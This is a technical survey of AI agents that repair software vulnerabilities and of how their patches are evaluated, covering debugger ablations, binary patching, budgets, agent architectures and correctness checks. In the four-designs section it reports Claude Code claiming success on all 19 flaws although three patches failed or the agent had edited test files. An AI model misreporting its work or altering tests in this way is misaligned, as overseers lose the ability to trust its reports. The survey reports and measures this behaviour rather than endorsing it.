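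Sun and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a debugger with CVE-2022-1286, a flaw in the Ruby implementation mruby that PatchAgent could not repair. To save time, mruby caches the code for each method name. When a program deleted a method, mruby did not clear its cached entry, and a later call used that entry and crashed. The crash trace showed only the later call, because the function that deletes methods had already finished. A debugger can show that the call is using an outdated entry, and a watchpoint on that entry leads back to the function that should have cleared it.

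The researchers ran DebugHarness on 200 SEC-bench tasks with three models. Each task had a limit of 75 iterations and $1.

| Model | Solved rate | Mean iterations | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.5% | 18.7 | $0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 24.6 | $0.64 |
| GLM-5 | 94.5% | 13.6 | $0.17 |

An iteration here is one turn of the model's loop, which is smaller than one of VulDebugger's debugging rounds. The agent repaired over 70% of the flaws within 30 iterations and rarely succeeded after 40. These figures depend on SEC-bench's weak check, which a patch can pass by fixing only the symptom.

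Sun and colleagues also ran the only clean test of a debugger's value among these studies. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same 200 tasks, DebugHarness solved 179. It solved 164 (82.0%) with GDB but without rr and pwndbg, and 154 (77.0%) with no debugger at all. The full debugging tools brought a net gain of 25 tasks, or one in eight. The researchers used a statistical test meant for separate sets of tasks, although the tasks were the same. Even in a paired test under the least favourable assumptions, however, a gap of 25 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Memorised fixes can't easily explain the gap either, since the same model was used in all three settings.

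The debugging features helped with some types of flaw more than others. Without them, the solved rate for null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing, fell from 90.8% to 70.8%. For overflows on the heap, the memory a program requests while running, it fell from 92.9% to 84.7%. Stack overflows were about as easy to repair either way, probably because the sanitizer report already contains most of the information the agent needs. The agent solved five flaws only when it had no debugger. Most of these involved compiler optimisation, which rearranges a program to make it faster and can leave the debugger with wrong line numbers or missing variables. Liu and colleagues met the same problem. VulDebugger missed three flaws with the constraint but repaired them without it, because the constraint directed the model to variables that the compiler had removed.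 Compiling the test version with less optimisation should help in both cases.

The comparison with other systems favors DebugHarness even more, but is much weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues compare its 89.5% with 67.5% for VulnResolver, 57.5% for PatchAgent, 37.5% for SWE-agent and 20% for OpenHands. All used DeepSeek-V3.2, but the figures for the other systems come from an earlier paper that tested them on only 80 SEC-bench tasks. Even without a debugger, DebugHarness scored 77.0%, well above all of them. If the two sets of tasks are about equally hard, more than half of its lead over PatchAgent comes from something other than the debugger, such as DebugHarness's advice on each type of error.

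### Repair without source code

Someone who needs a fix for an abandoned or closed-source program may have only its machine code. A decompiler translates that code into text that looks like C, with made-up names such as `v4` and `a1` in place of the programmer's own. An agent can read this text, but to repair the program it also has to turn the edited version back into working machine code.

*SCRIBE* (Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2026) explains why that often fails. In one example, a function fills in a structure, which is a group of values stored in a fixed order in memory. The decompiler showed the structure as seven unrelated variables. The decompiled code still described the right steps, but a compiler can put separate variables in a different order, and another function that expects the original structure would then read the wrong values. The compiler reports no error, so an agent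 could write a correct fix and still break the program.

SCRIBE recompiles only the functions that need a patch, keeps their original memory layout, and connects them to the rest of the program, which it leaves untouched. The researchers used it to patch 13 of 14 real CVEs in two collections of GNU tools. Eighteen people of varied experience patched every flaw they received when they had SCRIBE, and 3.7% when they didn't. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 100% of the time with SCRIBE and 0% without it.

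This is a large effect from a controlled comparison of actual vulnerability repair. But it measures the value of a tool that makes decompiled code usable, which is more than a decompiler provides. The method also starts with functions that somebody has chosen to decompile, so it gives little evidence of whether an agent could find the root cause in a large program without source code. The idea predates agents. *Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation* (2022) let older repair programs work on a few decompiled functions, and 70 to 89% of individual functions survived decompiling and recompiling. That is far more than the 30% or less in the later study of vulnerable functions, which suggests that the success rate depends heavily on the programs and the method.

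Agents may not need a decompiler to understand a program. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 puzzles from hacking contests, in which the solver studies a program without its source code to find a secret input. Claude Code solved 15 with a decompiler and 17 without. Codex solved 14 either way. Agents without a decompiler could still use debuggers and disassemblers, which list a program's machine instructions. In one puzzle, the decompiled code appeared to call a function that never runs, and several agents analysed that function and derived a wrong answer. A difference of two puzzles is too small to show that decompilers do harm, but the results suggest that the agents did not depend heavily on them.

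These were fairly small programs, and the agents had nothing to repair. Sessionize's *Your AI Is Only as Smart as Your Decompiler*, the abstract of a researcher's talk, is much more pessimistic about the systems from the AI Cyber Challenge. It describes them as almost entirely dependent on good source code, with an understanding of programs that collapses without it. Both accounts could be right, since analyzing a puzzle is very different from analyzing a large commercial program. Existing patching benchmarks can't settle the matter because nearly all of them supply the source, so how well agents can diagnose and repair a flaw without it remains largely unmeasured.

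### Whether stronger models still need special tools

The PatchAgent and VulDebugger ablations used GPT-4o, and the DebugHarness ablation used DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models are well behind current ones. In the test by Shen and colleagues, Codex, a general-purpose agent, stopped the PoC in 97.3% of 300 SEC-bench tasks when run with GPT-5.6 Sol. DebugHarness reached 94.5% on 200 tasks with its best model. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but a strong model in an ordinary framework doesn't need a purpose-built debugging system to do well on this benchmark.

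Run-time information can still help an agent with a shell, which can start a debugger if one is installed. The agent can also add a line that prints a variable, rebuild the program and run the PoC again, which answers many of the same questions. The version of DebugHarness without a debugger had to rely on static information about the program, so its drop of 12.5 percentage points may overstate what a debugger would add to Codex or Claude Code.

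Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) also found that changing the model usually made more difference than changing the agent framework, which typically shifted the result by only a few patches. The team ran four frameworks with their default tools on the 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge final. All four let the model search code and run commands, so the comparison can't show what would happen without those abilities.

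Some of the measured gains will probably shrink as models improve, because correcting line numbers and translating formal conditions into English made up for mistakes that stronger models make less often. Even a stronger model can't deduce a constant in a file it hasn't opened, or a value that depends on a particular run. It still needs a way to get them, though general tools may be enough.

SEC-bench is now a poor test of whether debuggers help, because GPT-5.6 Sol left only 8 of its 300 tasks unsolved. A debugger could raise that model's score by at most 2.7 percentage points. PatchBench would be a better test, because all its flaws have their root cause outside the crash trace, and debuggers are designed to help trace a bad value back to its origin.

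## Build instructions, retries, budgets and agent design

An agent's score also depends on what evaluators tell it about the project, how many attempts and how much money they allow, and how its designers organised its loop of model calls and tool use. In *Vul4Py*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly repaired 4 of the 100 flaws without tools, 22 with the agent framework SWE-agent, 29 with Trae Agent and 41 with OpenHands.

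### Build instructions

Le and colleagues isolated the effect of giving the agent build and test instructions. They ran OpenCode, an open-source agent framework, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 twice on all 112 of their flaws, with a limit of 30 minutes and 500 turns per flaw each time. In one run, the prompt contained the scripts that the evaluators used to build the project and run its regression tests. In the other, the agent had to work out how to do both from the project's files.

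| Language | Flaws | PoC pass rate without scripts | PoC pass rate with scripts | Maintainers' tests passed without | Maintainers' tests passed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C++ | 25 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Go | 62 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Rust | 25 | 80.0% | 84.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| All | 112 | 74.1% | 77.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% |

Most Go and Rust projects build and test with a few standard commands, such as `go build` and `cargo test`, so the scripts added little. C and C++ projects use many different build systems, often with custom scripts, and an agent can't check its patch unless it can get the project to compile.

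The 20-point gain in C and C++ is a difference of five flaws, and the researchers ran each condition once. Even if the scripts turned five failures into successes and no successes into failures, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about one time in sixteen. There is good reason to expect the scripts to help, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Results on the maintainers' tests, which check that the program behaves as its developers intended, changed much less. With the scripts, the agent's patches passed these tests for two more flaws in C and C++, one more in Go and no more in Rust. Building a project lets an agent check whether the crash is gone, but doesn't show it what behavior the developers wanted.

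Maintainers know how to build their own software, so the results with build scripts are probably closer to real use. The difference matters most when readers compare scores from two benchmarks, because papers often don't report what the agent knew about the build.

### PoCs that the agent can read

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues always gave the agent the build scripts and varied whether it also received the PoC. For Go packages, the PoC is a short program that triggers the flaw by calling the package's functions, and the researchers put its source code in the prompt. For C and C++, they gave the agent the location of the PoC file.

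The PoC raised the pass rate from 69.4% to 95.2% in Go but left it at 92.0% in C and C++. Le and colleagues attribute this difference to what the agent can learn from each kind of PoC. A Go PoC is a program that shows which function fails and how the caller expected it to behave, whereas a C or C++ PoC is a binary file that shows only that some input causes a crash.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The agent already had a sanitizer report for the C and C++ flaws and stopped the PoC in all but two of them, which left almost no room for improvement. Many of these PoCs also weren't binary, since the study's inventory lists ten binary files, ten text files and five C programs. The result may therefore mean only that a PoC adds little once the agent has a crash trace.

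The Go gain is also smaller on the maintainers' tests, where the pass rate rose from 41.9% to 48.4%. That is only four more patches, compared with sixteen more that stopped the PoC. The PoC was part of the evaluation, so an agent that received it could revise its patch until the PoC no longer worked.

### A hidden delay

Some failures are caused by something other than the model or the information it received. While running Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Le and colleagues noticed that some tasks took tens of minutes longer than the agent's commands should have needed. The same commands finished in under a second when the researchers ran them by hand in the same container, and they found nothing unusual in the agent's transcript.

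The researchers found the cause in the log of the proxy program that forwarded the agent's requests to the model. Before each shell command, Claude Code sent a request to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check that the command was safe. The researchers had configured the proxy only for the main model, so these requests received no answer. Each one timed out after about 120 seconds, and Claude Code then ran the command anyway.

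Fifteen commands would use up a 30-minute limit. The evaluator would then record a failure, as if the model had been unable to repair the flaw. The effect is worst on large projects because the agent needs more commands to explore and test them, so the model would wrongly appear to be bad at large projects. The researchers solved the problem by redirecting the safety check to a model that the proxy could reach. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed monitors such hidden requests.

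### Learning from a failed attempt

When a patch fails, the evaluator can return the error output and let the agent try again. Team Atlanta allowed up to three attempts per flaw. After each attempt, the team's software applied the patch, compiled the program, ran the project's tests and replayed the PoC. If a step failed, the agent received that step's output.

A compiler error usually points to a line in the patch, and a failed regression test shows that the patch has broken something else. A new sanitizer report can lead the agent towards the root cause. Suppose an agent working on the photo-album program shortens the title only in `show_title`. If the evaluator then prints a label, the new crash trace would include `print_label`. Two crashes caused by the same long title suggest that the program should have rejected it earlier, in `title_fits`.

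A failed patch may also introduce a new vulnerability, according to *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), and that vulnerability remains in the next attempt if the agent builds on the failed patch. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers security repairs to code written by language models, found that extra rounds helped most when the edit was local and a check could clearly show whether it had worked. In whole projects, the model often spent later rounds dealing with side effects.

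One way round this is to discard the failed patch but tell the agent what went wrong. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) restarted failed runs with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it had failed. Success rose from 34.1% to 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 10.6% to 15.4% with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers report that agents restarted without this feedback mostly failed again. But the agents had to find the flaw as well as patch it, so the feedback may have helped mainly with finding it.

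There is little evidence on how many attempts to allow. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) observes that designers of repair tools often choose a small fixed number without testing it.

### Larger budgets

Shen and colleagues tested whether their $5 limit per task was holding agents back on PatchBench. They let three agents spend up to $25 per task and evaluated the patches after every $5 spent. A task counted as solved only if the patch also stopped related crashing inputs and preserved the program's normal behaviour.

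Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the tasks at $5 and 61.5% at $15, then did not improve further. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 44.1% to 46.4%.

For Codex, the gain was five tasks out of 213. In the main test it had reached the $5 limit on only about 14 tasks, so it had usually stopped on its own. It failed 87 tasks in that test, but in 81 of them its patch did stop the PoC. The agent could run the PoC but not the evaluators' additional checks, so in those 81 cases it had no failing result to react to, and a larger budget was of little use.

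The researchers ran every model at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. They didn't test a higher setting, which might help the models make better use of a large budget.

A larger budget helps agents find flaws far more than it helps them patch flaws. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 920 flaws, using the PoC and the projects' own tests as checks. When the agent was given a PoC and only had to write the patch, it succeeded in 84.1% of cases with a $10 limit and 85.8% with no limit. When it had to find a flaw first, removing the limit raised its success rate from 37.9% to 62.6%. An agent that is still looking for a flaw has no working PoC, so it has a clear reason to keep searching.

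A more expensive framework doesn't necessarily repair more flaws. In *Vul4Py*, Trae Agent cost $7.52 per flaw on average and repaired 12 fewer flaws than OpenHands, which cost $1.32. The researchers had set a limit of $3, but Trae Agent had no way to enforce it.

### Four designs on the same flaws

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge:

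- A fixed workflow collects the code around the crash, requests a patch from the model and tests it. If the patch fails, the workflow adds it and the error output to the prompt and repeats the same steps.
- A single agent has tools for searching, editing and testing, and the model chooses which to use next. After a failed test, it continues from where it is.
- In a multi-agent system, separate agents retrieve code, diagnose the cause, plan the repair, write the patch and test it. If the patch fails, another agent analyses the failure and sends the work back to an earlier stage.
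- A general coding agent, here Claude Code, has a shell and other general tools. It keeps its own list of things to do and can write scripts to examine the project.

Every system received the PoC, the project's tests and the code change that had introduced the flaw. Having that change makes the cause easier to find than it often is in practice. A patch passed if it stopped the PoC and the project's functional tests succeeded.

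| Design | Solved with GPT-5 | Solved with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 37,000 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 95,000 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 111,000 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 | 179,000 |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost. The medians cover successful repairs of flaws that at least two of the systems fixed.

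Claude Code did best, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its flexible tools and planning, but it patched only three more flaws than the single agent. The ranking of the other designs depended on the model. The multi-agent system came first with GPT-5 and last with Sonnet 4.5.

When the work was divided among agents, easy flaws took few calls and hard ones took many. With GPT-5, most successful repairs needed five to eight agent calls, but one needed 60 because the system kept going back to code retrieval and planning after failed patches. In the failed runs that the researchers examined, the system mostly kept retrieving code without settling on where the fault was.

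Claude Code usually used more tokens than the other designs, but the amount was more predictable. With the same model, the single agent used more than two million tokens on each of two flaws, while Claude Code never used more than 370,000 on any flaw in the comparison.

Claude Code's weakness was checking its own work. It reported success on all 19 flaws, but in three cases the patched program failed the functional tests or the agent had changed the test files. One failure involved a flaw in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, that let a malformed server address start an endless loop. Claude Code stopped before it had checked its patch against every PoC. A fixed workflow can't skip the tests, though it is less adaptable. All six combinations of the other designs and models repaired this flaw, and the fixed workflow with GPT-5 used fewer than 3,000 tokens.

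### Specialised systems, general agents and the model

Two general coding agents, Codex and OpenHands, solved more of PatchBench than three systems built specifically to repair vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues took the three best systems from the AI Cyber Challenge final and updated them with current models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex solved 59.2% of the benchmark, OpenHands 58.2%, Buttercup 42.7% and RoboDuck 29.6%. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, solved 48.4% using both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. It could spend $20 per task because it runs four groups of agents at once, each with its own $5 limit.

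Shen and colleagues trace part of Atlantis's deficit to features that made up for the weak planning of older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of its agents may change only a single function per patch. Another rewrites its whole set of patches from a fixed template on every attempt. A stronger model doesn't need such restrictions, which waste money and prevent it from exploring the code freely.

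Buttercup and RoboDuck more often failed to deliver a patch. Buttercup produced none in 23.5% of the tasks because its retrieval component couldn't find the relevant code. RoboDuck ends its run if it can't apply a patch and has no other patch in place. It also lets the model stop when its confidence in a repair is too low.

When these two systems stopped the PoC, they solved the task about 60% of the time, much like Codex. Their main problem therefore seems to have been producing a patch that stopped the PoC, though they may have done so only on easier tasks.

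Team Atlanta found that the model usually matters more than the framework in general agents. The team compared ten combinations, and the clearest improvement came from replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. A company's own framework gave its model no consistent advantage. GitHub's Copilot, which can run models from several companies, did better than Codex when both ran GPT-5.3 Codex, and better than Claude Code when both ran Opus 4.6. But each combination ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

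PatchBench found a similar pattern. With OpenHands, the solved rate ranged from 31.5% to 58.2% depending on the model. Replacing OpenHands with Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by only one percentage point, though replacing it with Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate by nine.

Shi and colleagues found a similar gap with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which patched 77.4% of 615 flaws when run in Claude Code and 68.9% when run in OpenHands. They noticed that OpenHands often read entire files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. Reading whole files raises the cost and quickly fills the model's context window, the most text it can take into account at once.

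The 19-flaw gap between OpenHands and SWE-agent in *Vul4Py* shows that the framework can still matter a great deal, at least with an older model. Xu and colleagues go further, concluding that a system's design and the number of times it revises its work matter more than the model alone. Their comparison includes designs that restrict what the model can do, whereas none of Team Atlanta's four frameworks does. Among frameworks that let the model search, run commands and revise its work, the differences are usually smaller than those between a weak model and a strong one.

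### Choosing among several patches

Evaluators can run several agents on the same flaw and choose among their patches instead of giving one agent more attempts. Team Atlanta tested this on the 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge final. It gave the patches that passed the automatic checks to a selector, Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex. The team told the selector that some patches might still be wrong but gave it no other guidance. The team had already reviewed all 630 patches from its ten combinations by hand, so it could judge the selector's choices without further review.

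The researchers tested the selector with three to ten candidates. They first looked at flaws for which at least one agent had written a semantically incorrect patch, meaning one that passes the automatic checks but doesn't properly fix the flaw. On these, the selector did better than every individual agent for every number of candidates except seven and eight, where it tied with the best agent. Over all the flaws, it consistently matched or beat the best agent.

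Team Atlanta explains that comparing patches makes mistakes easier to see. In the photo-album example, one agent might shorten the title in `show_title` while another corrects the limit in `title_fits`. The first patch looks reasonable by itself, but the second reveals an earlier mistake.

Three candidates gave the best results on average. One trial with eight did better by a single patch, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of agents. Team Atlanta doesn't establish why more candidates didn't help. A likely reason is that the agents often fail on the same flaws, since the ten combinations used only five models. If the first three patches are all wrong, the next few may well be wrong too, and if one is right, further candidates mainly give the selector more chances to pick a wrong one. The result comes from one set of flaws and one run of each agent, so another set of agents might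 need a different number.

Three agents with a $5 limit each could spend as much as one agent with a $15 limit. Tripling the limit gained Codex only five tasks on PatchBench, so running different agents may be a better use of the money, but nobody has compared the two directly. Selecting among the agents' patches also helps only if at least one of them is correct. The 11 agents on PatchBench solved 146 of the 213 tasks between them, and the best one solved 126, so even a perfect selector with access to all their patches would have solved only 20 more tasks than the best agent.

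## How to decide whether a patch is correct

A correct patch removes the vulnerability for every possible input and otherwise leaves the program's intended behaviour alone. Nobody can test that in full, because even a small program accepts far more inputs than anyone could run. Evaluators therefore combine several checks, each of which covers part of the question. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

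| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds | Invalid code | Anything the program does when it runs |
| The PoC no longer triggers the flaw | Patches that don't stop the reported failure | Other inputs that reach the flaw, and broken features |
| Regression tests pass | Damage to behaviour that the project already tests | Damage to untested behaviour |
| Related triggering inputs no longer work | Patches that block only the PoC | Inputs that nobody generated, and broken features |
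| Output on harmless inputs matches the reference | Changed or missing behaviour, even without a crash | Behaviour that the inputs don't exercise |
| The maintainers' test passes | Departures from what the developers wanted | Whatever the test leaves out |
| An expert approves the patch | Faulty reasoning and poor design | Subtle mistakes that the expert overlooks |
| A proof covers a stated property | Every violation of that property, within set limits | Anything the property doesn't mention |

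The order is only approximate because the checks detect different faults. If a patch deletes a whole feature, the patched program may be proven never to crash and still fail an ordinary regression test.

### The build, the PoC and the old tests

A successful build shows only that the compiler accepts the edited code. In Python it shows even less, because many errors appear only when the faulty line runs, so *Vul4Py* omits this check.

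When the PoC is rerun, a patched program may stop with an error because it has properly rejected a bad file. An evaluator who treats every error as a crash would fail a good patch. The scripts that Le and colleagues wrote report a failure only when the program crashes because of the vulnerability.

The PoC might also stop working for a reason unrelated to the patch. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) guards against this by requiring the PoC to work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in a small trial passed this test, though the researchers relied on the agent's own record of each run. The test shows that the patch stopped the PoC, but the symptom patch for the photo-album program would also pass.

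The PoC check is reliable when it rejects a patch. Among 734 results in the experiments by Le and colleagues, only one patch failed the PoC check but passed the maintainers' test. The problem is that the check also accepts wrong patches.

Some flaws never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks unstated rules about how it should work. A missing permission check is one example. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs, so the evaluator needs a test that specifies the correct behaviour. *Vul4Py* uses such tests, each of which fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

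In this benchmark, six repair systems together produced 119 patches that passed the test for the flaw, but the projects' regression tests rejected 15 of them. Two researchers compared the remaining 104 with the developers' fixes and judged 98 to be equivalent. The other six left out conditions that the developers' fixes handle but the tests don't cover. Some of the 15 rejected patches may have been correct, since a broad edit can break a fragile, unrelated test.

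Regression tests were less useful in Le and colleagues' study. For each of three Claude models, between 95% and 97% of patches passed them. An empty patch would also pass, because the vulnerable program already does. The tests often don't cover the behaviour that a bad patch changes.

### Related inputs and harmless inputs

When a patch blocks the PoC, an attacker can look for another way to reach the same flaw. *P2Patch* (2026) tested a system that attacks its own patches on 101 CVEs in C, C++ and Java. In 41% of runs, the system bypassed patches it had already accepted.

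PatchBench tests for this with generated inputs, and also checks that a patch hasn't changed what the program does with ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues compare three versions of each program: the vulnerable version (V), the version with the reference patch (R) and the version with the agent's patch (A). They set two conditions:

- **Security:** for every input that triggers the target sanitizer error in V, A must run without a sanitizer error.
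- **Semantics:** for every input that R accepts, A must run without a sanitizer error and produce output equivalent to R's.

The security condition allows A either to reject a dangerous input or to process it safely. The semantic condition uses R as its standard because a correct fix may deliberately change V's behavior. The mruby fix, for example, makes the program handle calls that it used to get wrong.

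Since nobody can run every input, the researchers approximate both conditions by fuzzing V in two stages of ten minutes each. First, a directed fuzzer starts from the PoC and generates inputs that follow the same path through the program up to some branch, then diverge. These include close variants of the PoC and harmless inputs that pass through the same code. The project's ordinary fuzzer then explores more widely. The directed stage found a median of 33 new triggering inputs per flaw, compared with 4 for the ordinary stage.

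The researchers run all these inputs on V and R, sort them into two sets, and apply this rule:

```
crashing = inputs that cause the reported crash in V but not in R
harmless = inputs that cause no sanitizer error in V or in R

Accept A only if all of these hold:
  1. for every x in crashing:  A(x) has no sanitizer error
  2. for every x in harmless:  A(x) has no sanitizer error
  3. for every x in harmless:  output of A(x) = output of R(x)
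  4. A passes every project unit test that R passes
```

The original PoC belongs to the crashing set. Line 1 is the security check, and the other three make up the semantic check.

For line 3, the researchers modified each fuzzing program to record what it produces, such as decoded values or generated files. They built and ran R three times and dropped any input whose output varied. In some projects, the fuzzer's raw bytes were too malformed to be useful. For example, RDKit, a chemistry library, returned the same failure value for all of them, which would have made any two versions look alike. To fix this, a script wraps the bytes in a minimal valid file. A task needs only one harmless input with comparable output, so this check may be weak for some flaws.

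In the photo-album program, comparing output can expose a bad patch without a crash. Suppose the fuzzer produces an album with a sixteen-letter title and no pages. V opens it safely because it never draws the title. R rejects it because the title is too long. The version with the symptom patch, which only shortens the title in `show_title`, still opens the album, so its output differs from R's.

To measure the effect of this comparison, Shen and colleagues removed line 3 and kept the other checks. The solved rate rose by an average of 8.1 percentage points across 11 agents. The increase ranged from 4.7 points for RoboDuck to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5, but it could include correct patches that the check had wrongly rejected. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers read all 18 patches that had failed only this check and found that none properly fixed the vulnerability. They did not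 report such a review for the other agents.

Even the full set of checks accepts some bad patches. When the researchers reviewed accepted patches by hand, they found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis only partly fixed the root cause (nine and seven patches, if the review covered every accepted patch). These patches changed more of the program than necessary, and none of the generated inputs exercised the extra changes. Shen and colleagues suggest finding the missing inputs with symbolic execution, which calculates which inputs would reach a chosen piece of code.

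Meta's AutoPatchBench used a related comparison in 2025. It looks for a function that leads to both the agent's edit and the developers' edit, then compares that function's arguments, local variables and return values in the two patched programs. Security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had stopped the PoC and survived ten minutes of fuzzing, and approved only 5. The automatic comparison accepted all 5, but also 7 of the 39 that the experts rejected.

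Shen and colleagues object that comparing values inside a program can reject good patches, because two programs may reach the same result by different steps. That didn't happen in Meta's sample, but five correct patches are too few to settle the question. Neither method can be complete, since no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. Meta therefore had to make some arbitrary choices, such as treating the two versions' behaviour as the same if both ran out of time.

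### The maintainers' test

PatchBench's security condition requires only that a dangerous input no longer does harm. A test written by the project's maintainers is more specific and may check that the root cause is gone, that nearby features still work, or that the fix follows the project's specification. Le and colleagues excluded flaws whose fixes came without such a test.

They illustrate the value of these tests with a flaw in PHP's `range()`, a function that returns a list of values between two limits. PHP gives each type of value an internal number, and `range()` added the numbers for its two limits to decide whether both were text:

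```c
if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING)
    /* treat the limits as numbers */
else
    /* treat the limits as text */
```

Some mixed pairs reached the same total as two pieces of text. PHP then read a number as if it were text and crashed.

PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check for mixed types, so that PHP would treat such pairs as numbers. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch, which checks both limits just before PHP reads them as text and raises an error if either isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's earlier tests.

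But PHP is supposed to accept a number and a piece of text together, so `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the text to a number and return a list of numbers. The developers' patch does this, while the defensive patch raises an error. The maintainers' test makes this call and checks that the result exactly matches the expected list, so only the developers' patch passes. With the defensive patch, a website that used such calls would stop working properly.

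PatchBench's comparison of outputs might not catch this mistake. Le and colleagues give `range(9.9, [])` as the PoC, but in the title of the PHP bug report they cite, the crashing call is `range(9.9, '0')`. If that call crashed V, PatchBench would put it in the crashing set, whose outputs it doesn't compare. The defensive patch would then pass because an ordinary PHP error isn't a sanitizer error. PatchBench's unit tests could still catch the mistake because they come from newer versions of each project, which may include the test that the maintainers added with the original fix.

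A test written by a project's maintainers checks only the cases its author thought of, so a patch can pass it and still be wrong. Such tests also exist mostly in well-run projects, so the vulnerabilities that come with them are not a representative sample.

### When a strict check rejects a good patch

Sometimes the test setup is at fault. In Fiber, a Go web framework, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly fixed the root cause. It then expanded an existing test to cover the fix, as instructed, and imported a networking package in the test file.

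The maintainers had changed the same test as the agent and added the same line. Le and colleagues stored the maintainers' test as a list of edits to the original file, and the tool that applies such edits has to find the exact old text. Because the agent had already changed that text, the tool applied none of them, and the evaluator recorded a failure even though the maintainers' test had never run.

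Collisions like this affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before they add the maintainers' test. They also recommend that reports distinguish tests that could not be applied from tests that ran and failed. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) advises buyers of patching tools to ask how the vendor counted such errors.

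*Decided or Open?* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how often a test setup makes mistakes of this kind. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly. If that fix lies entirely within the function the model rewrote, the copy has to pass, so any copy recorded as failing points to an error in the setup. An evaluator can count these cases from old results without running anything again.

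In other cases the test runs properly but accepts only one of several good designs. Suppose the developers of the photo-album program decide to shorten long titles when an album is loaded, and add a test that expects a fifteen-letter title. An agent might instead correct `title_fits` so that the program rejects the album. This patch also removes the flaw, but it fails the test. The maintainers may well prefer shortened titles, so whether the failure should count as an error depends on whether the score is meant to measure security alone or also the behaviour they want.

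Le and colleagues treat the pass rate on maintainers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality, because some good patches fail those tests. They don't say how many of the failing patches a maintainer would have accepted. The pass rate isn't a strict lower bound, since some patches that pass may be wrong.

Comparing a patch's outputs with those of a reference patch can also leave its correctness unclear. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an audit of 877 patches for ordinary bugs in Python projects. In generated tests, 260 of them behaved differently from the reference patch. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Sometimes nobody had specified what the program should do with the input, and sometimes the reference patch had changed the behaviour by accident.

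The 18 Codex patches in PatchBench were much clearer. One likely reason is that Shen and colleagues had removed unrelated edits from their reference patches by hand, leaving fewer accidental differences. Their reviewers also had a specific vulnerability to look for.

### Expert review

An expert can recognise a well-designed patch even when no test was written with that design in mind. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), reviewers work out the root cause from the crash report and the proof of concept (PoC), then judge whether the patch repairs it or only adds a guard where the program crashed. Their judgement is usually reliable, but manual review is too slow for a large backlog of vulnerabilities. Some evaluators use a language model instead, but its verdicts also need checking.

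Experts also disagree. In *Vul4Py*, the two reviewers' agreement before discussion was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their question was fairly narrow: whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' fix. Whether a patch is good enough to accept leaves more room for opinion, and a reviewer who demands equivalence may reject a sound alternative for the same reason a maintainers' test does.

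### Formal proof

A test covers only the inputs that somebody runs, while a formal proof can cover every possible input because it is a mathematical argument about the program. Another program checks each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

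The project began with the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses to feed inputs to each library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software turned these programs into precise statements for Claude to prove. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A proof that a program can't crash won't succeed while the program can still reach such a bug, so attempting the proof also tests the fix.

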